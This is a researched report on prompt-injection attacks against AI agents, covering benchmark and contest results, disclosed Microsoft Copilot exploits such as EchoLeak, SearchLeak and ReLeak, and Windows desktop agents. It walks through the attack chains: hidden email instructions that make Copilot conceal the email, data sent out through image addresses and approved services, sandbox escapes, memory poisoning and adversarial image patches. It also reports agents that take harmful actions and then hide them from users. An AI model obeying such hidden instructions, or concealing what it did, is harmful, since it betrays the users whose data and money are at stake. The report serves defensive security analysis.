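The ranking can also put a source in the wrong place. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on agents worked more often when the instructions were in tool descriptions or user-installed skills than when they were in emails and other outside content. They suggest that agents treat emails as external but treat their own tools as part of themselves. If so, training has taught models to distrust instructions in obvious places such as emails, and attackers have a reason to use tool descriptions and skills instead.

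Ranking sources helps least when the user delegates authority. If the tenant tells the assistant to do whatever the landlord's letter requires, the letter's instructions have the same rank as the tenant's own. The model then has to judge whether the tenant would have wanted each instruction, which it can't determine from the ranking.

### Benchmarks and public competitions

Researchers first measured injections with fixed tests. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 tasks by VentureBeat's count, checks whether an agent obeys malicious instructions in the results of its tools. It gave developers a common measure, but Chen and colleagues object that it simply adds those instructions to the end of prewritten results. The test doesn't respond to what the agent does, and no attacker adapts. Results for Spotlighting, Microsoft's method of marking outside text for the model, depend heavily on whether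 the attacker adapts. Microsoft reported that Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 20% to a level too low to detect, but the adaptive attacks described earlier beat it nearly every time.

Chen and colleagues built a more realistic test with over 50 imitations of services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. An automated attacker refined its injections, and the software then checked whether the harm had happened, for instance whether money had moved. Agents built with Google's development kit did worst, with indirect attacks succeeding 55.7% of the time. The most robust agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, still failed in about a quarter of the tests. Some agents refused a harmful action after they had already carried it out, so a refusal on the screen does not prove that the attack failed. This apparently happened because the agents had sent several tool requests together before considering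 what each would do.

The largest body of evidence comes from human attackers in public contests run by Gray Swan, a security company, where anyone can attack leading models for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest that included attacks by an agent's own user, such as getting a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. A later contest focused on indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI companies took part in the work.

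Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and let the attacker write one piece of outside text. In one, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. Many products log an agent's actions, but few users will read a long log.

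Attacks succeeded against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. The difference looks smaller when counted by scenario. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini in each of the 37 scenarios of the main rounds. Opus resisted nearly every attempt, but with about 12,000 attempts, attackers succeeded against it in 13 scenarios, or 35%.

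These figures are also lower because they count only attacks that the model concealed. Gemini carried out the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. The 16% figure is more relevant to users, who lose their files whether or not the model hides the attack.

Successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts on every model, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. Attacks that had worked on Opus also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One group of nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as evidence of a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions. As in AISI's comparison, more capable models were not reliably safer.

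The contest was in some ways easier for attackers than reality. They saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a real fraudster would have to guess both. But the contest attackers had to succeed in a single turn, and a real fraudster can send another email. The organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. In a later rerun of successful attacks on one model, Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on, compared with 35% with it off.

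The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further contest rounds in the first quarter, April, June, July and August of 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios for each round, so a lower attack success rate in a later round might reflect harder scenarios as well as better models. The participating companies also receive the successful attacks on their own models, which is good for security but gives them an advantage in later tests that resemble earlier ones.

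### Repeated attempts and the newest models

Anthropic has published the most detailed results, so its models appear in this evidence more often than other companies' models. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI reported one score in one setting for GPT-5.5, and Google published no scores for its Gemini 3 models. Poor published results do not necessarily mean that a company's models are more vulnerable than those of a company that publishes none.

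The table shows how often attacks succeeded as the attacker made more attempts. The tests differ, so only figures from the same test can be compared.

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
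| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's later test | – | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, the same later test | – | 2.0% after 15 |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which adds that rival models reached rates as high as 92%. If the attempts had been independent, the expected rates would have been:

1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 38%

1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99%

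The measured rate is close to the prediction after ten attempts and far below it after a hundred. Evidently, attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail on every attempt in others. A company deploying an agent would want to know which kind of scenario its product resembles, and it can't learn this from an average.

Whether a prompt injection succeeds depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a coding environment that limited what it could do, but mostly failed when it operated a graphical interface in extended reasoning mode. VentureBeat reported that in the graphical interface, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without extra safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

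Safeguards have helped far more in web browsers. When Anthropic tested its browser extension with an adaptive attacker, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone. The original safeguards reduced that only to 7.6%, but an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. Even so, the company called a 1% success rate a "meaningful risk" and wrote that no browser agent was immune.

Progress in 2026 has been fast but uneven. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, concluded from the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticizes the card for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Opus 5 followed in July with the large improvement shown in the table. No attack on it succeeded in browser tests across 129 scenarios, according to The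 Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so good results on injection tests do not mean that every related risk has fallen.

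### Whether the problem can be solved

In December 2025, two months after releasing its Atlas browser, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection might never be fully solved. The Decoder mentions this admission in its article asking whether Opus 5 has solved the problem for browsers. The two positions define "solved" differently, so they conflict less than they seem to.

One reason for optimism is that attack success rates against comparable models have fallen by more than half within months. The rates also differ so much between companies that training and safeguards clearly make a difference. Filters never eliminated spam, but they made it rare enough that people kept using email. If injections became equally rare, most users would not care that the underlying weakness remained.

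The pessimistic case is that models lack the guarantee of a parameterised query, which works even against attacks nobody has thought of yet. A test result covers only the attacks in the test. Even zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, and attackers will look for different ones. Dziemian and colleagues conclude from their results that training is not enough, and that developers need to design systems that prevent untrusted text from controlling the agent.

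A low success rate is also less reassuring when the attacker can reach many people. If a hidden instruction works on 0.1% of the assistants that read it, a fraudster who emails it once to a million people whose assistants read their mail can expect about 1,000 victims. Spam also relies on volume, but a spammer has to fool the person, while a hidden instruction only has to work on the assistant.

On present evidence, no model offers a guarantee against following hidden instructions, though the risk is falling quickly for the best models. How much the remaining risk matters depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. A bad summary of a web page does little harm, and a user can check it, but a payment to a stranger may be impossible to reverse. David C concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

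## Data theft through Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft's Copilot is an obvious target for hidden instructions because it can reach most of what an office worker reads and writes. Many companies have bought it, so security researchers have studied it closely. Between August 2024 and December 2026, they published at least nine sets of attacks on it. Most of these could have stolen private data from a company, but all nine were demonstrations.

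### The products called Copilot

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products, and news reports often leave out which one is involved. Copilot Personal, the consumer chatbot, can use the current conversation, anything it has stored about the user from earlier chats, and any personal accounts the user has connected.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the version that organisations pay for. It works inside Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams, and searches the employee's email, calendar, chats and stored files. It searches with the employee's permissions, so it can find any file the employee could open, including one that a colleague shared too widely by mistake. Copilot Cowork, an agent within Microsoft 365, uses the same permissions to carry out longer tasks and can run code.

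On a Windows computer, Copilot is mainly an app for using these online services. With permission, it can also read the computer's files or view its screen, and Microsoft has begun to add agents that operate the desktop. However, the nine published attacks targeted the online services. They exploited what Copilot could access through the user's account and did not give the attacker control of the user's computer.

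### Bargury's demonstrations in 2024

Michael Bargury's talk at Black Hat in August 2024 attracted wide coverage as proof that Microsoft's AI was easy to hack. Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect, argued that an attacker needs a way in, an instruction that Copilot will follow, and a way to get data out or do other damage. Willison's three conditions for data theft, published the following year, are similar but describe what the product can do rather than what the attacker must achieve.

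For the first half of the talk, Bargury assumed that the attacker had already taken over an employee's account. Copilot then made the attacker much faster by searching the whole workspace for sensitive information and writing to colleagues in the employee's own style, with a malicious link in each message. *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that Bargury also got Copilot to reveal information that the user had no permission to see. Bargury's slides describe a narrower problem, a way around data loss prevention software, which restricts documents labelled as sensitive. Companies do not label everything, and the slides note that Teams messages never carry labels.

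Microsoft's controls stopped some attacks. Copilot deflected suspicious questions, could end a conversation, could reach the internet only through Bing, and removed links and images from its answers. Partway through his Black Hat talk, Bargury showed a scorecard that still listed getting in from outside and getting data out as failures.

The second half of the talk dealt with the first of these failures. Copilot searched messages from inside and outside the company without distinguishing between them, so an attacker could feed it text by sending an email. In one demonstration, the email gave false bank details for a supplier. When an employee asked Copilot for the supplier's details, it gave the attacker's account number. A similar email could make Copilot direct an employee to a fake login page.

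The attacker did not need a stolen password but had to guess roughly what the employee would ask. Bargury showed that the attacker could also control Copilot's citations, which should otherwise help a careful employee notice a strange email, and make the false answer appear to come from a genuine file.

Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response said that the company appreciated the work and was working with Bargury to address the problems. Lazzaro notes that the attacks were proofs of concept and that rival office assistants have similar weaknesses. The wide coverage fairly described the risk of false answers. But several of the most dramatic demonstrations showed what an intruder could do after breaking in, and the outsider's attack tricked an employee into sending money and did not steal data.

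### EchoLeak

On 11 June 2025, the start-up Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack in which an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said the team had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

One email was enough because Copilot searched the mailbox itself and had access to the internal files that the attacker wanted. The employee did not have to open the message. Goldman's article describes Copilot as scanning email in the background, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains more precisely that the attack took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the attacker's email. The EchoLeak attack was zero-click because employees with Copilot ask such questions anyway.

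Microsoft had three protections in place against this kind of attack, and each of them failed.

The first defense was a classifier that looks for prompt injections in incoming content. The email contained instructions for Copilot but read like an ordinary business request to its recipient, and the classifier let it through. One of the instructions was not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer gave no sign that an outsider was involved.

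Copilot then put the most sensitive information it had found into a web address in its answer. A second protection should have removed links to outside sites, but it missed links written in one valid format. If the attack had stopped there, the employee would still have had to click the link.

The attackers avoided the need for a click by having Copilot present the address as an image, because the application loads images automatically. The third protection, a content security policy, allows a page to load material only from a list of approved sites. The list did not include the attackers' server, but it did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch material from other addresses on request. This service passed the request on to the attackers' server with the private data in the address. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

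Three layers of protection gave less security than one might expect, because anyone with a Copilot subscription can test them one at a time on their own account, as often as they like, before emailing a victim.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and then completed the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss considered five months very long for such a repair and attributed the delay partly to how new the problem was. According to Reddy and Gujral, the changes included removing images and the overlooked kind of link from content arriving from outside. Microsoft also reportedly gave organisations a way to stop Copilot using outside messages in some situations. That restriction helps prevent malicious instructions from getting in as well as data from getting out, but an assistant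 that ignores mail from customers is less useful.

EchoLeak received the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and, as The Next Web reported, a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. An outsider could exploit it without an account or any mistake by the victim, which makes the high score understandable. Microsoft said that no customers were affected.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system, and say people had largely considered such attacks theoretical. That is an overstatement, because by June 2025 Willison had listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated data theft. Goldman's narrower description of EchoLeak as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent is easier to defend.

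### The disclosures of 2026

Researchers published at least seven more findings in 2026. In the last column, "None reported" means that the published accounts describe only researchers' demonstrations, which does not rule out an attack.

| Case | Product | What the user has to do | What the attacker gains | Repair | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt, January | Copilot Personal | Click a link | Personal data that Copilot can reach | Fixed in January | None reported |
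| SearchLeak, June | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Click a link | Emails, security codes and files | Fixed by mid-June | None reported |
| Word worm, July | Copilot in Word | Use an infected document as source material | False figures in new documents, which spread the attack | Two fixes had failed by 28 July | None reported |
| ChatMate, August | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask about a malicious document | Microsoft 365 data, chosen question by question | Listed as CVE-2026-32193 | None reported |
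| CoSnitch, August | Microsoft Copilot | Open a malicious link | Sensitive data, and false entries in Copilot's memory | Fixed by 19 August | None reported |
| Cowork sandbox bypass, August | Copilot Cowork | Run an add-on found online | Emails, files, chats and data from connected services | Mitigated by 19 August | None reported |
| ReLeak, December | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask an ordinary work question | Confidential emails, chats and files | Fixed on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November | None known to the finders |

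In each case, Copilot or a program it was running used the victim's access on the attacker's behalf. The attacker only had to get text or code to Copilot through an email, document, link or add-on, and didn't need the victim's password.

### Attacks that start with a link

Varonis, a data security company, found Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, which all begin with a link. Some of their similarity may come from what this one team was looking for.

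In the Reprompt attack, the victim only had to click a link to Microsoft's own site, which opened Copilot with the attacker's request already in place. According to Varonis's description, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, the attacker kept control after the victim closed the chat. Further instructions came from the attacker's server, so inspecting the original link did not reveal what data the attacker would ask for. The flaw was in Copilot Personal, which does not normally have access to an employer's files, so it mainly endangered consumers, although Varonis writes that the attack bypasses companies' security controls entirely. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026.

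Training a model to rank instructions by their source may do little against this kind of attack, because text from a link can reach the model as though the user had typed it, whereas an instruction hidden in an email arrives as part of the email. A defence is therefore better placed in the software that accepts the link.

SearchLeak used the same one-click technique on the business version, despite its additional safeguards. The possible damage was much greater because the attacker could reach an employee's inbox and the company's files. Inboxes often contain one-time codes for logging in to other services. As TechRadar explained, Varonis combined prompt injection with two ordinary web flaws, one in how the page displayed an answer and one in how Bing fetched addresses. Neither flaw would have achieved much by itself. Companies have long treated such flaws as fairly minor when they expose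 little, but when an assistant can search a whole mailbox, an attacker can use them to send out what it finds.

CoSnitch added a way to make the attack last. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Varonis used malicious links and persistent memory poisoning, which plants false notes that stay in the assistant's memory. Greshake and colleagues had already shown this technique in their own assistant. It makes it harder to tell whether a repair has worked, because blocking the link doesn't by itself remove a false note that is already stored. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers.

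### The Word worm

Håkon Måløy, the Norwegian data scientist behind the Word worm, published the finding in *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) on the personal blog En Klype Salt. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one place to another. Here, the worm is text that spreads when Copilot copies it.

Måløy gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that someone has hacked. The employee asks Copilot to use the analysis in a financial report. Hidden instructions in the analysis make Copilot change the company's own figures and copy the instructions into the report. If a colleague later uses that report as a source, the same thing can happen again, even though the colleague never saw the original document.

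Unlike the other cases in the table, this attack sends nothing to the attacker, so blocking links and images would not stop it. It could also be harder to notice than theft, because a wrong number in a report looks like a human mistake. By the time somebody finds it, several other reports may contain it. However, the worm spreads only when people reuse infected documents with Copilot, so it would move much more slowly than a conventional worm that needs no human help.

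Måløy reported the problem privately to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. A new editing feature released on 3 April stopped the attack as originally worded, but by 9 April Måløy had reproduced the behaviour in that feature with a different instruction. On 14 July, Microsoft replaced the underlying model with GPT-5.5. The next day, Måløy reproduced the attack, including its spread, with the newer GPT-5.6.

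The first repair shows the limits of blocking one wording, and the second shows that a better model may not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every ready-made jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests that month, so a model that resists jailbreaks can evidently still follow hidden instructions.

*Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) popularised the figure of 144 days, which is the time between Måløy's private report and the public announcement on 28 July. Måløy had originally planned to wait 90 days but extended the deadline twice. Constantin also reports 30 million paid Copilot subscriptions, which indicates how many people might use the product, not how many documents the worm could reach.

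When Måløy published, customers could not fully solve the problem by changing settings. Måløy advised customers to treat outside documents as untrusted, review them before giving them to Copilot, and check Copilot's work before sharing it. This advice is sensible, but checking every figure against its source uses up much of the time Copilot saves.

### Escapes from the sandbox

Language models are unreliable at long calculations, so Copilot writes small programs to process spreadsheets or produce charts. It runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no access to the rest of the network. In August 2026, two companies described ways to bypass this isolation.

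*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes ChatMate, an attack by the security company Rubrik. When a user asks Copilot about a malicious document, the attacker gains a live connection to the user's Copilot. The attacker can then ask it a question and read the complete answer before deciding what to ask next. In most earlier attacks, the attacker had to decide in advance what to look for. With ChatMate, an attacker who found a mention of a merger could immediately ask for the contract.

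Rubrik presents ChatMate as the first documented case of what it calls remote prompt execution, but Lahav acknowledges that Reprompt already let later instructions depend on earlier answers and that the two attacks are closely related. The sandbox escape was the clearer advance. *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026) describes how a single Word document "broke out" of the sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8.

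The other company, PromptArmor, assesses the risks of AI products. Its *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes an employee who asks Cowork to compare a contract with a proposal, using a skill found online. The skill produces a proper comparison, but one of its files contains a malicious program. That program could reach the attacker's server from inside the sandbox, collect commands and return the results. If the employee pressed the stop button, the agent's turn ended but the program kept running.

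PromptArmor's demonstration depended less on deceiving the model than the other attacks did. The employee chose to upload a stranger's program, which security departments have warned against for decades. PromptArmor writes that a prompt injection could also have exploited the bypass. Either way, the sandbox should have contained the damage, and an employee who presses a stop button can reasonably expect everything to stop. PromptArmor reported the problem on 24 June, and Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August, 56 days later.

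David C's advice to set firm limits outside the model still holds despite these escapes, because any bugs in a sandbox are ordinary software bugs, which programmers know how to find and repair.

### ReLeak

The network security company Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025, and the team that had found EchoLeak tested Copilot again. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three new zero-click attacks. Like EchoLeak, each began with an unread email that Copilot found while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft's protection against injections blocked none of them.

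*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the three attacks sent data out. In the first, Copilot put private information into the address of an image, and Bing fetched the image from the attacker's server. In the second, Copilot saved an Office or PDF file containing such an address, which another Microsoft service contacted while processing the file. The third used Copilot's ability to run code in a sandbox. Microsoft's documentation said that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, but according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), traffic still got through.

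Microsoft had closed EchoLeak's route through Teams, and by June it had fixed the SearchLeak flaws, which included a route through Bing. Cato reported ReLeak between 29 July and 20 August, and one of ReLeak's routes again ran through Bing. Each new ability Microsoft gave Copilot, such as saving files or running code, had created another possible way for data to leave. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

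That judgement is reasonable about how attackers get in, since a hostile email could still control Copilot more than a year later, but it is a little harsh about the repairs. Microsoft fixed the code route on 17 September, between four and seven weeks after Cato's report, whereas EchoLeak took five months to fix. The last of the three repairs took about three months, or slightly more. None of the fixes required customers to install anything. However, they do not show that Copilot now recognises hidden instructions, and Cato still regards its failure to distinguish them from legitimate ones as the underlying weakness.

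### Headlines, severity scores and commercial interests

Nobody is known to have committed crimes using these flaws, but some headlines could make readers think that criminals had been stealing data through Copilot since the summer. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" that looks to steal data from victims. The "hackers" were Cato's researchers, who reported the flaws to Microsoft and waited for the repairs. The headline of *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) is misleading in the same way, although the article's summary correctly attributes SearchLeak to security researchers.

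SearchLeak's severity scores are just as confusing. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) gives Microsoft's score as 6.5 (medium) and the US National Vulnerability Database's as 7.5 (high). The scores differ because Microsoft took into account that the victim has to click a link, while the database's assessors decided that the attack needed no action by the user. Varonis called SearchLeak critical, and TechRadar wrote that Microsoft had rated it 10 out of 10, but Expert Insights' figures are more credible because it explains the difference between them.

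That one decision can account for the whole gap. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that any outsider can easily exploit over the internet, and that fully exposes data without allowing changes to it, scores 7.5 if the victim doesn't have to act and 6.5 if the victim does. Microsoft seems to be right to count a click as an action, but the difference is small in practice because somebody in a company with thousands of employees will probably click.

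Microsoft gives flaws its own severity label, separate from the CVSS score. It labelled ReLeak's code route critical, though the score of 8.6 is only "high" on the CVSS scale. Journalists who confuse the label with the score can make a flaw sound worse than its score suggests. The Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 35* (2026) gives CoSnitch a score of 8.8, which is also "high" rather than "critical".

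Apart from Måløy, most of the researchers who found these attacks work for companies that sell protection against them. Zenity, Aim, Cato, Varonis, Rubrik and PromptArmor all benefit when customers worry about AI assistants, so they have a reason to give attacks memorable names, claim that an attack is the first of its kind and demonstrate the worst possible outcome. A demonstration also shows only that an attack can work, not how often it would succeed against employees whose mailboxes and questions the attacker cannot see.

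Microsoft's responses, as well as the companies' own accounts, support the central findings. Microsoft publicly thanked Aim for reporting EchoLeak, confirmed the behaviour that Måløy reported, and repaired most of the other flaws. Its advisories are good evidence that a flaw existed and help to check exaggerated claims of severity. But Microsoft has its own commercial interest in keeping customers confident in Copilot. When it repairs a flaw on its own servers, customers have no version number to check and largely have to trust that the repair works. Two of ReLeak's three CVE entries were still reserved when Cato published, so outsiders could not yet read the full records.

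The evidence about real attacks is the weakest. Cato says it knows of no use of ReLeak against real victims, but a security company sees only its own customers and tests. Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers is stronger evidence, because Microsoft runs the service and can check its records for signs of an attack. But EchoLeak's email contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email, and the stolen data left through one of Microsoft's own services. Such an attack could have gone unnoticed, although there is no evidence that one did.

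## AI agents that operate a Windows computer

A desktop agent works on the computer itself, unlike the online services in the Copilot attacks. It uses the mouse, keyboard and ordinary programs much as a person would. An attacker who takes control of one could change settings, delete files or install software. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks in test environments, and Microsoft has warned that they could affect its own agents.

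### Screenshots, actions and what an attacker can show

Suppose the tenant asks a desktop agent to save the landlord's letter in a folder for the flat. The agent's software takes a screenshot. In many agents, a program called a screen parser then makes a numbered list of the buttons, icons and text boxes. The model receives the screenshot, the list, the tenant's request and notes on earlier steps. It writes its next action in an agreed format, such as a click on item 12. The software performs the click and takes a new screenshot, repeating the cycle until the task is finished.

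Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, describe this cycle with three equations, which in words are:

Output = Model(screenshot, task, history)

Action = Interpreter(output)

New state = Environment(old state, action)

The interpreter is the program that turns the model's text into a click, a keystroke or a command. The environment is the computer, and its new state appears in the next screenshot.

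This design lets an agent use almost any program, including old ones that software can't control any other way. But it also makes everything on the screen part of the model's input, including advertisements, email previews, file names, notifications and the desktop wallpaper. Outsiders can supply many of these. In one experiment, a screen parser found 18 items on a plain Windows desktop and 62 on a social media page.

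For the attack to work, Copilot had to find the attacker's email in a search, but a desktop agent may only need to have the attacker's text or picture on screen while it works on something else. A developer also cannot easily set all the agent's steps in advance, because the correct next click depends on what the previous one brought up.

### The experimental agents in Windows 11

On 16 October 2025, Microsoft announced an experimental agent for Windows 11 called Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls in the user's programs to organise files, update documents or send email. A month later, Microsoft was gradually releasing it to Windows Insiders, who test unfinished versions of Windows.

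Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes the main safeguards. The agent has its own account, so Windows can give it fewer permissions than the user and record its actions separately. It works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user keeps working in theirs. The user can watch the agent, stop it or take over. Because the agent's session is separate, a user who tries to shut down while Copilot is working may see a warning that someone else is still using the PC.

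Microsoft switched these features off by default. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support page last updated that December, only an administrator can turn them on, but this turns them on for everyone who uses the computer. The agent can then ask to read and change files in six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, the main setting granted this access automatically. Later versions ask the user first, and for each agent the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it. The choice seems to cover all six folders together, so a user who wants help sorting holiday photos may also have to give the agent access to their tax documents.

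A separate account limits what a hijacked agent can do, but it does not prevent the hijacking. All three of Willison's conditions for data theft can still be present: private data in the Documents folder, files written by strangers in the Downloads folder, and a way for the agent to pass data on if it can send email.

User approval could stop a theft at the last step, but Microsoft describes it inconsistently. On the support page, the goal is for users to approve every request for their data and every action. In the October announcement, Microsoft says only that Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for sensitive steps. The weaker version is more practical, since approving every click would leave users with little time saved. But it depends on the system recognising which steps are sensitive, and a hidden instruction might make a harmful step look routine.

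### Microsoft's warning and the state of the features

Both Microsoft documents warn that malicious content in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead to "data exfiltration or malware installation". The support page adds that people should understand the security implications before enabling an agent.

When the features reached Insiders, Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's new agentic AI features introduce new security risks introduced by AI* quoted the warning and noted that the features were off by default. The article found "several red flags" despite Microsoft's limits. This was mostly fair, although Microsoft had already published the warning with the October announcement. The article also reported that Microsoft had ensured that agents log everything they do, but the support page lists logging among the principles that agents must follow, which is weaker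 evidence that every agent already did so.

In late 2025, Microsoft still described the agent workspace as a private preview. In an announcement of 7 October 2026, reposted as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, the company said that Copilot "will be able to" take action on a PC with the user's permission. The future tense suggests that Copilot's desktop agent had not yet been generally released.

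A more general safeguard is now available. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers in June, and eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reported their general availability on Windows 11 in October. A developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations that an agent may use, and Windows blocks everything else. The agent cannot change the list. Microsoft's explanation, reposted as *Microsoft Execution Containers*, is that "an agent cannot be its own security authority". It gives the example of a coding agent that may edit a website and read, but not change, the server's configuration.

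This follows David C's advice to set firm limits outside the model, and it would hold however persuasive a hidden instruction was, provided the container has no flaws of its own. Copilot's online sandboxes had such flaws. Even a sound container cannot detect whether the agent is using its permissions for the user or for an attacker. If the list allows access to both a folder of contracts and an email service, a hijacked agent could still send the contracts out. The protection therefore depends on how narrow the list is. Companies will also need to manage many such lists at once. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft planned to add this ability "soon" to Intune, its tool for managing a company's computers.

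### Pictures that control an agent

A person might notice an instruction written as text on a screen, but an attacker can also hide one in a picture that looks normal. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), at Oxford and Johannes Kepler University Linz, showed this in *MIP against Agent*. They call the altered area a malicious image patch. A program makes many small changes to the picture's pixels to find a version that makes the model write the attacker's commands. Zou and colleagues had used a similar search to find jailbreak strings.

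The experiments used Windows Agent Arena, Microsoft's test environment for agents on Windows. The altered picture covered about a seventh of the screen, either as part of the wallpaper or as a post on a social media site. The attacker tried to make the agent either open a pornographic website or run a command meant to exhaust the computer's memory. The agents ran on versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, Meta's open model that can read images.

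A picture made for one request and one screen worked every time with that request and screen. With other requests, it worked between 31% and 100% of the time, depending on the test. But it never worked after the desktop icons or surrounding posts changed, so it would have been nearly useless to a real attacker.

The researchers then made pictures using 12 requests and 12 screens together. These pictures worked 75% to 100% of the time on requests and screens not used to make them. With a different screen parser, they worked 24% to 98% of the time. In another test, the agent started from an empty desktop and had to navigate to the social media site on its own. The picture still worked in 38% to 67% of cases when the posts around it were new.

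The attacker needs a copy of the model, because the program uses the model's internal calculations to decide which pixels to change. One picture worked at least nine times in ten on the three versions of Llama used to make it, but failed on a fourth version closely related to one of them. Aichberger and colleagues note that earlier researchers had also failed to transfer such pictures between models. The text strings that Zou and colleagues found on open models worked on some commercial chatbots, so pictures seem to transfer less well than text, at least with the methods tried so far.

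The paper argues that if agents became as popular as chatbots, even a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the picture works on the model the agents use. If a company keeps its model secret and pictures made for other models don't work on it, the success rate could be zero however many customers the company has. People who run popular open models at home are more exposed, because attackers can download the same models.

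Aichberger and colleagues also describe a worm, in which a hijacked agent reposts the picture for other agents to see. They call this the first demonstration of its kind, but their experiments did not include an agent that spread the picture, so the worm is better regarded as a plausible proposal.

Blurring or cropping each screenshot might weaken the hidden signal, but it would also make small text harder for the agent to read. The paper also suggests a more promising defence, a separate checker that would see only the user's request and the proposed action, so the hidden signal could not influence it directly. The checker might easily block a command unrelated to the request, but it would have more trouble catching an email to the wrong person. Until better defences exist, the researchers advise people to avoid desktop agents or run them on a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with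 no sensitive data.

### From the model's output to actual damage

Aichberger and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model wrote exactly the attacker's commands. A real agent still has to carry out those commands, and many things can go wrong as it does. *AgentHijack*, published in September 2026, measured how many attacks fail at each stage.

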